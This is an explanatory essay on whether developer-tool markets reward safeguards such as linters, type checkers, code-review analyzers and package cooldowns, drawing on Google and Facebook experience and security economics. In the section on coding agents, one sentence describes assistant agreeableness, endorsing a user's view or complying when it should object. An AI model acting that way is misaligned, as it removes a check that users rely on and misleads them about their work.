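# Do developer tool markets reward or punish safety and verification features?

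## What safeguards in developer tools are and how adoption is measured

Developer tools are programs that people use to write, check, assemble and publish other programs. Many of their features speed up this work, such as an editor's ability to complete a half-typed line. A safeguard is a feature that checks, warns about, delays or blocks work in order to prevent harm or error. Safeguards create friction, which is the time, attention and delay they impose on the user. Programmers and their employers can mostly choose their own tools, which raises the question of whether they favour tools with safeguards or tools without them.

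Programmers have ignored some safeguards and adopted others. At Facebook, engineers acted on almost none of the probable faults that an analysis program listed every night. By contrast, many programmers have adopted TypeScript, a version of the web language JavaScript that adds a check on how code uses its data. According to InfoQ's *State of JavaScript 2025* (2026), 40 percent of respondents to an annual developer survey now write only TypeScript, and 6 percent write only plain JavaScript. Both cases involve a program that reads source code and reports faults in it, so the presence of a check alone cannot explain why programmers ignored one and adopted the other.

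### One code change, from editor to release

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes how the site prints delivery dates. While the programmer types, the editor can already run static analysis, which examines source code for faults without running it. A linter is a simple static analysis tool that flags suspicious or badly styled code, such as an "if" statement without braces around the lines it governs. In 2014 a fault of that kind, nicknamed "goto fail", made a widely used encryption library accept invalid security certificates. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) write in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* that Google's linter would have caught it. A type checker verifies that code uses values consistently with their declared kinds. If the new code tries to multiply a delivery date by a street name, the type checker reports an error before anybody runs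 the site. Checks that run in an editor have to be quick. In a book chapter on its own static analysis, Google puts the usual limit at one second and the ideal below a tenth of a second.

Next, the compiler translates the source code into a program that a computer can run. A compiler can print a warning and carry on, or it can report an error and stop. Google's engineers repeatedly found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so the company set its Java and C++ compilers to show none. A compiler check at Google now either stops the build or moves to a later stage. A misused date format once caused a large outage at Twitter, and Sadowski and colleagues note that the same code would not compile at Google.

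Automated tests then run the changed code and compare its output with what the programmer expects. They can catch faults that are hard to spot by reading the code, such as a date that is correct in London but wrong in Tokyo.

The programmer now submits the work as a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. Analysis programs can post their findings beside the colleague's comments. At Google, the reviewer can click "Please fix" on a finding, though the programmer may still decline. Google also has presubmit checks, which block a change until it meets conditions such as passing all the tests. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, offers a comparable setting called branch protection, which lets a project require an approving review before any merge.

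The new date code might need a list of public holidays that somebody has already published as a package, a reusable piece of outside software. Registries such as npm (mainly for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) store packages, and a package manager downloads and installs the ones a project depends on. Strangers can publish these packages, and a new version may contain a security hole or deliberately malicious code. A project can pin its dependencies, which means naming the exact version it accepts, or impose a cooldown, which is a wait before installing a newly published version. The package manager can also refuse to run install scripts, small programs in some packages that start during installation. Much depends on the default, which is what a tool does when the user has chosen nothing. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, mentions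 an open-source default that let strangers' install scripts run automatically for sixteen years before it changed.

At release, the project can sign the finished files cryptographically, so that users can verify where the files came from and that nobody has altered them.

Much of this work may be done by coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and complete programming tasks with some independence. According to Rojas, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Agents have their own safeguard, the permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. An assistant can also act as a check by objecting to a bad idea. Agreeableness, the tendency to endorse the user's view or comply with a request when the assistant should object, removes that check without anyone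 switching anything off.

### Four meanings of adoption

A statement that most companies have "adopted" a safeguard can refer to four different facts:

- Somebody bought it or, if it is free, downloaded it.
- Somebody installed it in a particular project.
- It is switched on and runs on the actual work.
- Developers act on what it reports.

Sales and download figures measure purchase. A configuration file in the project is evidence that the safeguard was installed, and comments or blocked changes are evidence that it runs. A researcher has to look at what happened to the code afterwards to learn whether anybody acted on the results.

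Measures of adoption can differ widely for the same tool, as they do for the free AI reviewer code-review-gpt. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied it among sixteen AI tools that comment automatically on pull requests. About 1,700 GitHub users had starred code-review-gpt, which is roughly like bookmarking it, making it the second most starred of the sixteen. The researchers found it in the configuration of 37 repositories (a repository is a project's store of code). Eleven of these had at least 50 pull requests, enough to be worth studying, and the tool had posted comments in nine of the eleven. Developers addressed 0.9 percent of its valid comments, compared with 60 percent for human reviewers.

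Code-review-gpt is one of the leading safeguards in its class by star count, but its fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolve, is close to zero. The other tools also showed a wide gap between being installed and running. Of 178 established repositories with one of the sixteen tools in their configuration, 66 had no visible comments from it. The researchers chose the tools in January 2025, and the default models they list include GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the fix rate is a poor guide to current AI reviewers, but the finding that these measures can differ widely still applies.

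A false positive is a warning about a fault that does not exist. Google instead tracks effective false positives, which are warnings on which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the warning is correct. For example, one of Google's Java checks flags code that searches a table for a value when the programmer probably meant to search for a key. If the programmer did mean the value, the warning is wrong, but it also points to a more clearly named command. If the developer happily switches to that command, Google does not count the warning as an effective false positive. Google does count a correct warning that the developer ignores because they don't understand it.

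The result also depends on which action one counts. FindBugs is a free static analysis tool for Java, and its lead developer, Pugh (2012), put its downloads at more than a million. In May 2009 hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing its warnings. By Pugh's figures, they said in more than 81 percent of their reviews that the fault must or should be fixed. Sadowski and colleagues report that the engineers looked at 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports on 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16 percent of those they looked at. Pugh's slides also list more than 1,500 issues removed within several days, so the number of fixes probably depends on what one treats as a single issue.

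Researchers have to automate measurement to cover thousands of projects, and automation introduces its own errors. OpenSSF Scorecard, for example, is a program that grades GitHub projects from 0 to 10 on eighteen security practices. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, collected its grades for about 147,000 npm projects. Only 14 percent scored above zero on branch protection and 24 percent on code review. For signed releases, Scorecard produced no score for almost 98 percent of projects, partly because npm developers tend to publish through the registry, which Scorecard does not check. An earlier version also gave full marks for safe automation settings to projects that had no automation.

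### What would count as reward or punishment

"The market" here means many separate decisions by programmers, the employers who pay for tools and the companies that make them. Several kinds of evidence can help show whether those decisions favour a safeguard.

| Evidence | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People move to the tool that has the safeguard | People move to a rival that lacks it |
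| Revenue | Sales rise after the maker adds it | Sales fall after the maker adds it |
| Retention | Customers renew and users leave it on | Customers cancel or users switch it off |
| Price | Buyers pay extra for it | Buyers take it only if it costs nothing |
| Imitation | Rivals copy it | Rivals advertise that they do without it |
| Removal | The maker keeps it, or makes it the default | The maker drops it, or turns it off by default |

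Each row needs a comparison, either with the same tool before the change or with a rival that differs in little else. Fast growth in a product that happens to contain a safeguard is weak evidence about the safeguard itself. The rows can also give conflicting results. For example, a company might renew its licence for a security scanner every year because an auditor wants to see one, while its programmers ignore every report. The seller then earns money from the safeguard without making the company's code any safer.

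Removal is the hardest of these to interpret. When Google replaced its code-review tool in 2011, it dropped the automatic FindBugs comments, partly because developers had lost confidence in FindBugs over its effective false positives. Google later disabled a web-page linter whose output developers routinely hid. In its current review platform, reviewers and authors can click "Not useful" on a finding. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10 percent, the platform team switches the analyzer off until its author improves it.

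Google had more success with other checks. Its C++ engineers had done well turning checks into compiler errors, and colleagues copied the design for Java in a tool called Error Prone. By January 2018, Sadowski and colleagues report, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to it. Some analyzers in the review platform began as optional, gathered users and then became defaults. Google's developers were apparently punishing noise, and they were keen to use checks that were accurate. But Google is one company with a central tools team, so it is a market only in a loose sense. Outside customers can't click a button to get a noisy linter's author to fix it, as Google's developers can.

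### Why cause is hard to establish

Most evidence on this subject comes from observing which tools people chose. The usual problem with such evidence is confounding, where a third factor influences both the choice of tool and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other.

Safer tools also differ from their rivals in other ways, which is one source of confounding. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* credits TypeScript's recent growth largely to its type checks, which catch common errors in AI-written code. TypeScript's designer, Anders Hejlsberg, whom GitHub interviewed for *TypeScript's rise in the AI era* (2025), points instead to how familiar AI models are with the language. Popularity figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

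How careful or busy a team already is also affects which tools it picks. Among repositories created in the past year, those with a configuration file for a coding agent had eight times as many commits (saved changes) as those without. Rojas notes that GitHub itself calls this a correlation. Active projects may just be more likely to set up an agent.

Two studies from North Carolina State University show how badly this can mislead. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared Scorecard grades with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 npm and PyPI packages. Each additional point was associated with about half a vulnerability more, the opposite of what the researchers expected, although the grade explained only 4 percent of the variation. They suggest popularity as one explanation, because heavily used packages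 attract more attackers and more testers, who both find vulnerabilities. The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it left out any that good practices had kept free of them.

Zahan and Williams tried again with their much larger set of npm projects and also counted vulnerabilities in dependencies. They used a regression, which fits one equation to all the projects, to adjust for each project's age, size, contributors, downloads and number of dependencies. This time, higher grades were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. They found the same with matching, which compares each high-scoring project with a low-scoring one that has similar characteristics. For the time that projects took to replace a vulnerable dependency, higher grades were linked to faster repair in the regression but slower repair in the matching. Higher grades went with faster repair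 in larger and newer projects and with slower repair in small, old ones, where Zahan and Williams suspect the practices are mostly extra work.

One of the eighteen practices behind the Scorecard grade is having no unfixed vulnerabilities, so a project with few of them would score better almost automatically. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from the better controls.

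Finally, nobody observes the losses that a safeguard prevents. Before Google made a certain arithmetic mistake a compiler error, its engineers found and fixed 31 instances of it. Code with that mistake no longer compiles there, so there is no record of how many failures the check has since prevented, if any. Searching finished code for remaining faults doesn't measure these losses either. Ayewah and Pugh (2010), in *The Google FindBugs fixit*, observed that few of the faults from the 2009 exercise seemed to be causing serious trouble in production. They inferred that developers had eventually found most of the important ones without FindBugs, which could have found them earlier and more cheaply.

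A survey by Sadowski and colleagues fits that reading. Developers judged 74 percent of the issues the compiler caught to be real problems, but only 21 percent of those found in code that had already been tested and reviewed. A buyer who tries a scanner on finished code will therefore tend to undervalue it.

Comparisons within a single tool avoid much of this problem. If a company changes only the default, or only when a warning appears, and the fix rate rises sharply, the team's carefulness and the tool's other merits are unlikely to explain the rise, because neither changed.

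## Who pays for a safeguard and who benefits

The person who chooses a safeguard is often not the person it protects. Banks are an early example. In the United States, a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal got the money back unless the bank could prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) reports that US banks spent less on security than European ones and still suffered much less fraud.

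The higher European spending puzzled Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with the likely explanation, that moral hazard makes people careless about preventing failures when they don't bear the consequences. The comparison covers only a few countries, and their banks may have differed in other ways.

Software can similarly separate the decision from the loss. When thieves steal card numbers from an online shop, its customers and their banks bear part of the cost, while the company that sold the shop its insecure software may bear none. In a 2025 call for government action, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that customers, insurers, the government and wider society ultimately pay when vendors underinvest in security, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as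 government efforts stall*.

Users also pass harm on to others. Anderson cites Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call such a side effect on outsiders an externality.

### Why sellers ship early and fix later

Anderson's argument that software markets undersupply security starts with the cost of making software. The first copy of a program may cost millions and the next almost nothing, so nearly all the income from an extra customer is profit. Many programs also become more valuable as more people use them, which is called a network effect. For example, programmers wrote for the PC before the Mac because they expected the PC to sell better, and customers then bought PCs because more programs ran on them.

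Switching is also expensive for customers, because they have files in the old format, staff who know the old program and add-ons that work only with it. Anderson cites a result from economic theory that a company's customer base is worth the total cost of those customers switching to a competitor. If switching would cost 10,000 customers $500 each, the customer base is worth about $5 million.

These conditions favour a few dominant companies, and a company that spends an extra year on security may lose the market to a faster rival. Anderson therefore considers the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" rational in many such markets.

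A platform such as Windows needs other companies to write programs for it, so its maker has to please those companies' developers as well as its own users. Security checks make the developers' work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, describe a later stage in which the vendor has won the market and then adds more security, often in a form that also makes it harder for customers to leave.

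This fits some developer tools better than others. A package registry has strong network effects, because its packages attract programmers, who in turn attract publishers. A registry that makes publishing slow or awkward risks losing both groups. A linter works about as well however many other people use it, and a team can often replace it easily, so its maker has less reason to rush. Anderson also notes that economists dispute parts of the theory of network effects.

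Shipping early is more attractive if repairs are cheap. A car maker that discovers a faulty brake has to fix every car, but a software company writes a patch once and sends it to everybody. If a patch costs $100,000 to write, that is $100 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and ten cents for one with a million. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model this difference mathematically in *Sell First, Fix Later* and find that a seller in a larger market has more reason to release a buggier product early and patch it afterwards. For ordinary physical goods, market size has no such effect on quality.

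Contrary to the usual complaint about software companies, the monopolist modeled in both the working paper and the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. A monopolist restricts its sales to keep the price up, so it has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patches. Users might have been better off with a useful but buggy program sooner. When Arora and colleagues add a competitor, the company whose product customers value more releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it also invests more in patching. A buggy early release therefore doesn't prove that the market has failed.

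Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005), in *Internet Security, Vulnerability Disclosure, and Software Provision*, are more pessimistic about security and conclude that the seller will invest too little in it. In their model, the seller charges everyone the same price, so it can charge no more than the least interested buyer will pay. If better security is worth $5 to that buyer and $50 to the average one, the seller can raise the price by only $5 without losing a customer, so it will invest as if security were worth $5 to everyone. This result depends on the assumption that the customers who value the software most still value it most after allowing for expected attacks. Without that assumption, the seller could even invest too much.

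Patches don't solve the problem in this model either. Attackers try harder when more computers are unpatched, so once everyone else has installed a patch, the last user gains nothing from installing it. As a result, some users always leave the patch uninstalled. Choi and colleagues point to the Slammer, Blaster and Sobig.F worms of 2003, which exploited holes that Microsoft had already patched. Their result differs from that of Arora and colleagues mainly because they hold the number of customers fixed and count the harm that unpatched users do to others. Fixing a product after release works well for ordinary bugs when users eagerly install the repair, but less well for security holes that many users leave unpatched.

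### When buyers cannot judge quality

Buyers could still reward a careful seller if they could recognise one. The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show what can happen when they can't. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who has an even chance of getting either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are left for sale, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers notice.

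The same reasoning applies to software. Anderson and Moore imagine one antivirus product at $10 and a better one at $20. Buyers who can't tell them apart have no reason to pay more, so the maker of the better product can't recover what it spent on quality.

Whether certification works as a remedy depends on who pays the inspector. Under an older US scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it meant to use itself. Under the later international scheme, Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation. Anderson argues that vendors then shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson took part in about half a dozen disputed cases and says the scheme proved satisfactory in none of them.

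Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects the comparison with used cars because the seller of a security product doesn't know how well it works either. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but this doesn't show whether it will reduce burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't settle the matter, since another burglar may look for a different gap. Grigg sorts markets by who can judge the product:

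| | Buyer can judge | Buyer cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Seller can judge | Ordinary goods | "Lemons", such as used cars |
| Seller cannot judge | Insurance, where customers know their own risks best | "Silver bullets", such as security products |

In Grigg's account, buyers of silver bullets mostly try to avoid blame. A company that suffers a break-in looks negligent if it lacked a product that all its competitors had, so companies copy one another and call the result best practice. A newcomer with a better product then has to persuade buyers to choose something their competitors don't use.

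The two accounts call for different remedies. A rule requiring sellers to disclose the quality of their products would help if they know it, but if they don't, somebody has to collect the information first, for instance by publishing what happened in past break-ins. Grigg admits to having only anecdotal evidence, but Anderson and Moore partly agree, calling security "even worse than a lemons market" when the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. CyBOK's *Security Economics KG v1.0.0 webinar slides*, a more recent teaching summary, take a position in between, which is that a vendor may sincerely think its product is secure, while customers have no grounds for trusting that opinion.

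For developer tools, Grigg's argument seems strongest where a safeguard has to stop an attacker, who can keep rewriting a malicious package until a scanner misses it. Ordinary mistakes, such as a misused date format, don't adapt to a type checker, so its maker can run it on thousands of known mistakes and count how many it catches. A sceptical buyer can do the same.

Direct evidence on the lemons problem is limited. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on interviews with more than 100 business and security leaders and concludes that the underlying problem is economic rather than technological. According to techUK (2020), the security vendor Garrison Technology paid for the author's time. Interviews are also evidence only of what people in the industry believe.

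*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how buyers behave. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". With no information about quality, participants delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, they did not simply abandon a bad market.

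Showing some participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Even with full information, participants delegated only about 58 percent of their predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and so earned around 20 percent less than they would have by always delegating. The experimenters fixed the supply of lemons, so the study can't show whether good sellers would leave the market. But it suggests that a simple, partly informative label can be useful, and that some buyers will pass up a product they know is good.

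### When a chooser will adopt

A simple condition brings these considerations together. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance of a loss in a given year.
- *L* is the size of the loss.
- *q* is the share of losses that the safeguard prevents.
- *s* is the share of the loss that falls on the chooser.
- *c* is the yearly cost of the safeguard in time and delay.

The chooser adopts the safeguard if *s* × *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

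Suppose a company is considering a cooldown for newly published packages. In this invented example, there is a 2 percent chance each year that a malicious package gets in and causes a $500,000 loss, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The cooldown would prevent half of that, or $5,000, and would cost the company $2,000 in delayed work. Everyone together would be $3,000 better off.

But the company bears only a fifth of any loss, and its customers bear the rest. The company therefore expects to save only $1,000, less than the safeguard's $2,000 cost, so it declines. It would break even if it bore 40 percent of the loss, since 0.4 × $5,000 is $2,000.

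The condition also shows what might change the decision:

- **Lower the cost.** The company adopts if the cooldown costs it less than $1,000 a year. At $100 an hour for a programmer's time, that is ten hours a year, or roughly twelve minutes a week.
- **Raise the company's share of the loss.** Legal liability is one way to push it above 40 percent.
- **Add a benefit unrelated to safety.** Anything worth more than another $1,000 a year to the company would be enough, such as fewer builds that break because of a hasty update. Money works too. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* models a vendor that gives a discount to users who let it install security updates automatically.
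- **Make adoption the default.** A company that did the calculation would still switch the cooldown off, unless doing so was more trouble than the $1,000 a year it would save. But many users never do the calculation and simply keep what they have.

The condition assumes that the chooser cares only about average outcomes. A company that fears ruin may pay more than its expected saving to avoid a large loss. The possibility of bankruptcy can also reduce what a company will pay. If a company has only $100,000 to lose, a $500,000 loss costs its owners at most $100,000, or a fifth of the total, even if the law holds the company fully responsible. Its creditors and customers bear the rest.

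A more serious difficulty is that hardly anyone knows the inputs. Grigg gives a similar formula for the benefit of a security product and argues that companies don't use it, though they routinely do much harder financial calculations, because they can't determine how likely an attack is or how much the product reduces the damage. If the company in the invented example bears the whole loss but knows only that the cooldown prevents between 10 and 90 percent of it, the yearly saving could be anywhere from $1,000 to $9,000, and a sensible manager could decide either way.

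### Where the market should do better

If this account is right, companies that bear their own losses should be more likely to adopt safeguards. If the company in the example bore 100 percent of its losses, it would spend $2,000 to save $5,000, so it would adopt the cooldown. Google, which runs much of its own software and is harmed when that software fails, has made some checks compulsory.

Yet programmers at both Google and Facebook ignored warnings when they were free to, although their employers had plenty to lose. The condition can explain this too, because the individual programmer bears the delay but little of the loss, which falls almost entirely on the employer. A large company therefore has reason to impose a safeguard that its programmers wouldn't choose. This fits what happened at both companies, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Google's programmers willingly used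 checks they found accurate.

Repeat buyers should also be harder to fool, provided they see enough losses to learn from. Suppose again that the yearly chance of a loss is 2 percent and that the safeguard halves it. After ten years, about 82 percent of companies without the safeguard will have had no loss, compared with about 90 percent of companies with it, so a single company learns almost nothing from renewing its licence ten times. An organisation that oversees 10,000 similar projects would expect about 200 losses a year without the safeguard and 100 with it, and would soon notice the difference.

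Grigg contrasts the British bank Barings, which collapsed after a single breach, with the card company Visa, which has millions of breaches a year and pays for them as a routine cost. Barings would have looked perfectly secure until the day it failed. Buyers can therefore probably judge safeguards against everyday mistakes better than safeguards against rare disasters.

Finally, safeguards should spread more easily if they benefit the adopter immediately. Some protect nobody until many people use them, so *q* starts near zero and everyone waits for others to adopt first. Anderson and Moore give the example of DNSSEC, a more secure version of the system that looks up internet addresses, which was having trouble gaining adoption when they wrote. SSH, which encrypts connections to remote computers, and IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, had already spread widely. A company could use either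 on its own machines and benefit immediately, whatever other companies did. These cases suggest that companies will adopt security products when they get the benefit themselves, although the products also differed in other ways, such as how hard they were to install.

### What changes in open source

Open-source software is usually free, so a maintainer who adds a safeguard can't charge more for the package. Its licence usually disclaims liability as well. Suppose signing each release takes a maintainer ten hours a year and saves users $5,000 in expected losses, spread over 50,000 projects. Each project gains ten cents a year, which is too little for anyone to bother paying for, and the maintainer gains nothing directly. One would expect few maintainers to add safeguards under these conditions. The low grades of npm projects for code review and branch protection are consistent with this,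 though automated grading misses some good practice.

Some maintainers are rewarded for their work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) lists reputation, job offers, consulting and paid add-ons. These rewards depend on people noticing the project, for example by reading its documentation or reporting a bug. A maintainer may therefore gain from a safeguard that users notice, but probably not from one that prevents an attack unnoticed.

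Open source removes one cause of the lemons problem, since anyone can inspect the code. But inspection takes time, and few users will do it for a free package. Access to the code also helps attackers. Anderson showed that, under idealised assumptions about how bugs are distributed, open and closed systems end up equally reliable, because reliability depends only on total testing time.

Anderson and Moore use another of Varian's models to predict who will do that testing. When security depends on everyone's combined effort, those who gain most relative to their costs do most of the work and the others free-ride. A large company that relies on a free package may therefore find it worth testing, which benefits every other user. Such help is less effective when security depends on the most careless contributor. If a project uses 100 packages and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting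 an attacker in, the yearly chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. A sponsor who makes ten of them perfectly safe lowers that chance only to about 9 percent.

Coding agents may be weakening the rewards that maintainers do get. An agent can select and install a package without its user reading the documentation or learning the package's name. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, have risen steadily, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue is down by nearly 80 percent. This is one company, and other things may have contributed to the fall in revenue.

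In a model by Koren and colleagues, such losses lead developers to share fewer packages, and the average quality of those packages falls. The outcome is better if only professional developers use agents and final users still deal with packages directly, because the agents then cut development costs without reducing maintainers' rewards. The model does not treat safeguards separately, but a maintainer who earns less from a package has less reason to spend unpaid time making it secure. For plausible parameter values, Koren and colleagues find that maintainers would have to earn almost as much per user as they do now to prevent a large decline in open-source software.

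## False alarms and the timing of warnings in static analysis

Many static analysis tools are free, so the main burden on programmers is the attention they require. Somebody has to read each warning, work out whether it is correct and decide what to do about it. Many programmers who approve of static analysis in principle find this too much trouble and do not use it.

### Why programmers don't use tools they approve of

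Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, 16 from one large company and four graduate students with industry experience. The developers first talked about the tools they had used. Most then ran one while thinking aloud, and at the end they described or sketched a better design.

All 20 programmers interviewed considered static analysis beneficial, but 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to customise, and 15 that they fitted badly into their work. Fourteen disliked the output, for example because there was too much of it or too many of the warnings were false. One recalled a long list from FindBugs, the free Java analyzer, as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Most wanted a tool to suggest a fix as well as report the fault. Every participant had already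 used such a tool, so we can't tell from the interviews why other programmers never try one.

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) reports a survey sent to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers, of whom 375 replied. About 37 percent of respondents ran an analyzer daily and 30 percent never did. Respondents ranked unwanted default checks first among the problems they had met, unclear messages second and false positives third. Almost all would accept a false positive rate of 5 percent, but only 47 percent would accept a rate of 15 percent, and 24 percent would accept a rate of 20 percent. The makers of Coverity, a commercial analyzer, aim for a rate below 20 percent.

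The complaint that analyzers miss too many faults ranked 14th of 15. Yet when developers in the survey had to choose, 50.7 percent preferred to find more real faults and 49.3 percent preferred fewer false alarms. Developers who care about missed faults may still rarely complain about them, because they see every false alarm but learn of a missed fault only if it causes trouble later.

Christakis and Bird also classified 256 urgent failures in 17 Microsoft services in early 2016. Reliability errors accounted for 65 percent of them, but developers had ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of fault they wanted analyzers to find. Security came first, followed by violations of best practice. Some of this mismatch may be sensible, since a rare security hole can do more damage than a common crash. Also, only 30 percent of developers thought an analyzer could have caught the reliability errors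 they encountered. A remark overheard at a review meeting, "oh, it'll crash, and we'll get a call", suggests that some were relaxed about failures.

### Infer at Facebook

Infer, a static analyzer used at Facebook, can follow a value through several procedures and find, for instance, where a program might crash because it tries to use a missing value. In its first deployment, Infer examined the entire code of Facebook's Android app every night. Its team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team believed that less than 20 percent of the reports were false positives, but developers acted on almost none of them.

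The team then ran Infer each time a developer submitted a change for review, and posted its findings as comments on that change. The fix rate rose to over 70 percent, though the analysis and its false positive rate stayed the same.

Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team and offered two explanations. The first was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives a report about one problem while working on another has to put aside the current one and recall the other. During a review, the developer is already thinking about the relevant code. The comments have to arrive quickly, while the review is still under way, so the team aimed for an average of 15 to 20 minutes per change, whereas analysing a whole program could take more than an hour.

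The second explanation was relevance. The right person to repair an old fault is often hard to find, and whoever caused it may have left the company. A comment on a new change usually reaches the person who has just introduced the fault.

Chance can't explain the difference, even though the sample was only twenty or thirty reports. If developers had been willing to fix 70 percent of the nightly reports, the probability that they would fix two or fewer out of 20 would have been less than one in a million. But the move changed more than the timing. The nightly reports covered old code, whose remaining faults had already survived testing and use, while the review comments mostly concerned new faults. Changing code before its release is also less risky, and a colleague can see whether the author has ignored a review comment. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of context switching,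 although a toolmaker who moves warnings into code review will generally get all these effects together.

Long lists of alarms can still be useful to people whose job is to read them. Zoncolan, another Facebook analyzer, looks for security and privacy faults. It comments on new changes too, but security engineers can also search and filter its full list of alarms. Facebook accepts more false positives from Zoncolan because a missed security fault can be very harmful. Facebook staff still acted on more than 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports.

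### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google had tried a nightly list several years before Facebook. From 2006, FindBugs ran every night over the company's Java code, and engineers could see the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, it was outside their usual workflow, and having to separate new issues from old ones distracted them.

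In the second attempt, a small team called BugBot sorted through each night's new warnings and filed bug reports on the most important. This included the "Fixit" week of May 2009, when engineers reviewed 3,954 of FindBugs's 9,473 warnings and fixed 640. The engineers thought most of the faults should be fixed, so doubts about the warnings can't fully explain why they fixed so few. Slides from Google list other reasons why developers left reported bugs alone. The report might have gone to the wrong person or be out of date, or the bug might be in old or test code where it did little harm. Developers also dismissed some bugs as unlikely or thought them hard to fix. Google concluded that it could not keep sorting warnings and filing reports by hand at that scale.

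The third attempt put FindBugs comments into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. It also failed, partly because effective false positives made developers lose confidence in it. The system sometimes presented old issues as new, and results could arrive late. Developers could also adjust their own filters, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings. One developer would clean up a certain kind of fault while a colleague who had hidden that warning kept adding more. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014, three years after Google dropped the comments, only 35 developers were using the remaining command-line version of FindBugs, and 20 of them had used it just once.

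Putting warnings into code review is therefore not enough if developers distrust them. Infer probably needed both good timing and accuracy to succeed, and Google had achieved only good timing.

### Compiler errors and better review comments

Google next tried stopping the build when a check found a fault, but only after repairing every existing instance of that fault. The first Java check of this kind covered a function that takes a value and an error message, and stops the program if the value is missing. If a programmer swaps the two, the function tests the message instead, which is never missing, so the test always passes.

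The team first ran the new check over all of Google's Java code and generated a correction for each fault. Another program split these corrections into small changes, tested them and sent each one to the code's owners. Once the owners had approved them all, Google turned the check into a compiler error. This prevented developers from adding the same fault again without breaking existing code.

A compiler error disrupts a programmer's work about as much as a tool can, because the code can't run until the error is fixed. Google therefore set strict conditions for these errors. They must be easy to understand and fix, preferably automatically. They must concern correctness rather than style and never stop correct code from compiling. Sadowski and colleagues add that such checks may slow compilation by no more than 5 percent.

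Under these conditions, developers accepted the errors with little complaint. In a survey of people who had received a correction to existing code, 57 percent were happy to have it, 41 percent were neutral and 2 percent objected. The tool's builders ran the survey, and individual developers could not decide whether the check was compulsory. But some teams voluntarily asked for checks that would block their own changes, most often highly specific checks with no false positives.

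An optional warning takes effort even though it blocks nothing, because the programmer has to judge whether it is right and whether it matters. An error that is always right and comes with a correction requires no such judgement, so it may take a few seconds to deal with, while a doubtful warning can take several minutes.

For faults that didn't meet these conditions, Google built Tricorder, a review platform where clicks on "Not useful" and "Please fix" determine whether an analyzer stays on. Its developers aimed to keep effective false positives below 10 percent. The rule for switching analyzers off was milder in 2015 than it later became. Google put an analyzer on probation when its share of "Not useful" clicks reached 10 percent, and might switch it off at once above 25 percent.

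Many of the complaints concerned wording. One check warned programmers who passed more values than placeholders to a function that inserts values into text. The function recognised only one kind of placeholder, but the warning didn't say so. About once a week, a developer who had used other kinds and thought the numbers matched reported the warning as wrong, although it was correct every time. The complaints ended after the team rewrote the message to name the accepted placeholder. For another analyzer, 75 percent of the bug reports came from developers who had misread its messages.

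Google also removed individual filters and let only whole projects customise their checks. This exposed faults in the tools that the filters had hidden. Objective-C programmers, for example, had hidden all results from a linter that treated their files as C++. When they no longer could, they reported the problem and Google fixed it.

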